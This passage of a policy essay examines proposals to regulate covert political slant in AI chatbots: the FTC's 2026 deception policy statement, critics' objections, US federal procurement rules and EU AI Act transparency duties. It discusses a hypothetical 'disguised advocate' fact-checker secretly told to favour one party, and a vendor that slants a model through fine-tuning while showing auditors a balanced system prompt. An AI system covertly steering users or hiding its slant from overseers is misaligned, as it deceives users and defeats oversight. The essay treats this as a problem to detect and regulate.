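Labelling a source's owner takes less judgement than rating its reliability. FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government, and points out that companies could do this without judging whether the material is true. But someone would still have to decide which governments are adversaries. FDD lists Turkey, a NATO member, beside Russia and Iran as a country that tries to shape chatbots' answers with state propaganda. A rule that labelled every state-controlled outlet, including those of allies, would be easier to apply impartially.

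### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some hidden slant as consumer fraud. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material (important to the consumer's decisions).

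The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems' answers to aim at accuracy because companies market the systems as giving the best answers that technology and resources allow. A company that deliberately steers the answers towards another objective without disclosing it may therefore be deceiving its customers. Mistakes caused by technical limits don't count as deception, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

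Disclosure may cure the deception, but PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

The election fact-checker would be a clear case. If its operator disclosed beside every verdict the instruction to favour party A, the fact-checker would become an open advocate and the deception would end. An evaluator that leaned towards A by accident would probably fall outside the proposal, which covers only deliberate steering.

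The FTC had not finalised the statement by the end of August 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as proposed and gave no effective date. A final version would tell companies how the FTC interprets existing law but wouldn't create new law, and a court could disagree with the FTC's interpretation.

Some critics accept part of the argument. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives they wouldn't reasonably expect. He also agrees that motive is irrelevant, so a company couldn't excuse a hidden slant by saying it had acted under political pressure. The State Attorneys General (2026) agree with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements.

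A regulator can also order companies to hand over evidence that an outside auditor could get only through a leak or with the operator's permission. In 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to submit detailed reports on child safety, according to PPC Land. It could presumably demand system prompts and fine-tuning records in the same way.

### Would the government be taking a side?

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. They recall that in 2004 the FTC received a petition to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

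EFF and its co-signers imagine the same policy for newspapers. A federal agency would decide which papers had put ideology ahead of accuracy and make them change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. The groups add that a future commission could use the same power over what models say about climate science or vaccines.

The FTC's examples include "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", and Sayyed observes that they all point in one political direction, which gives critics reason to worry. The FTC also exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits without showing that consumers expect them. In effect, Sayyed applies a swapped-side test to the regulator, because if hidden steering is deceptive for one objective, it should be equally deceptive for any other.

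This objection comes from more than one political camp. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC's criticism of state AI laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The libertarian Cato Institute also agrees with the FTC about state laws, but compares the proposal to a warning the agency sent to Apple News in February 2026.

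The FTC's evidence is thin as well. It cites a finding that users accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows reliance, but not what people believe about how companies train their models. He regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, a vague boast that the law doesn't treat as a promise. He also notes that a single news story about one employee's remarks is the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP counts only one example in the proposal that isn't hypothetical.

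EFF and its co-signers argue that accuracy is an incoherent standard for a language model as a whole. Developers can't make a useful model without choosing which answers to reward, so there is no unaltered version to compare it with. This is a good argument against grading an entire model, but we can still check particular statements, such as a claim that rents fell by 4%. Sayyed is about right to accept accuracy as a benchmark for factual questions and reject it for advice about a marriage.

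Much of the remaining dispute concerns state law. The FTC argues that Colorado's AI law, which makes companies liable for discriminatory outcomes, could push them to distort accurate answers. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) responds that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deception, and that only Congress can override the states. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. Sayyed thinks a company could satisfy both governments by following the state law and disclosing that it does so.

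### A narrower rule

The critics' best arguments still allow a more modest policy. Sayyed would limit the FTC to verifiable claims, such as that a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. Such a rule would not cover "Our answers are objective," but it would cover "No party funds or instructs this fact-checker," which a contract or system prompt could prove false.

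The FTC could then act against a disguised advocate without deciding whether any of its verdicts were right. In a 1967 case about health books, the FTC likewise judged the publisher's advertising but not the books' contents. Szóka and colleagues also describe a 2021 case in which a court declined to assess the medical advice in a diabetes guide but found two misrepresentations in its advertisements. They would probably still object if the speech were political, since they argue that the FTC has authority only over commercial speech. A free fact-checker run for a political party might fall outside the FTC's authority altogether.

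The rule would also need to specify what companies must disclose. EFF and its co-signers think courts might allow a rule that makes companies publish facts, such as a system prompt, but not one that makes them declare that they put ideology before accuracy. Disclosing specific facts also seems to protect people better, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot lost influence only when people saw its hidden instructions.

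### What the American government buys

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Under the order, officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the principles, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

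The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. It tells agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

These documents would expose a careless vendor, but a vendor that had slanted a model through fine-tuning could still hand over a balanced system prompt. FDD complains that agencies still can't inspect training datasets or the systems that retrieve sources. To detect a disguised advocate, an agency would therefore also need to test the model's answers, preferably without telling the vendor when.

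EFF and its co-signers accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, because a government may choose which speech to adopt. They object to using the FTC to extend it to everyone else. The order's list of distorting ideas includes none from the right, so an agency that applied it literally could reject a model for a left-wing slant and accept one with an equal right-wing slant.

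### European transparency duties

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act doesn't require chatbots to be politically neutral, and readers can learn from these disclosures that a machine wrote a verdict, but not whom the verdict is meant to help.

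Article 53 comes closer to showing where a model's training data came from. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, they list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The list could reveal heavy use of a large state broadcaster's content, but it would probably leave out a small site that contributed a few thousand articles.

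The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence how people vote, which would bring much stricter duties. However, it defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system openly advertised as a way to win votes for party A would be covered, but the operator of a disguised advocate would describe it as an impartial fact-checker, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise before the stricter rules applied.
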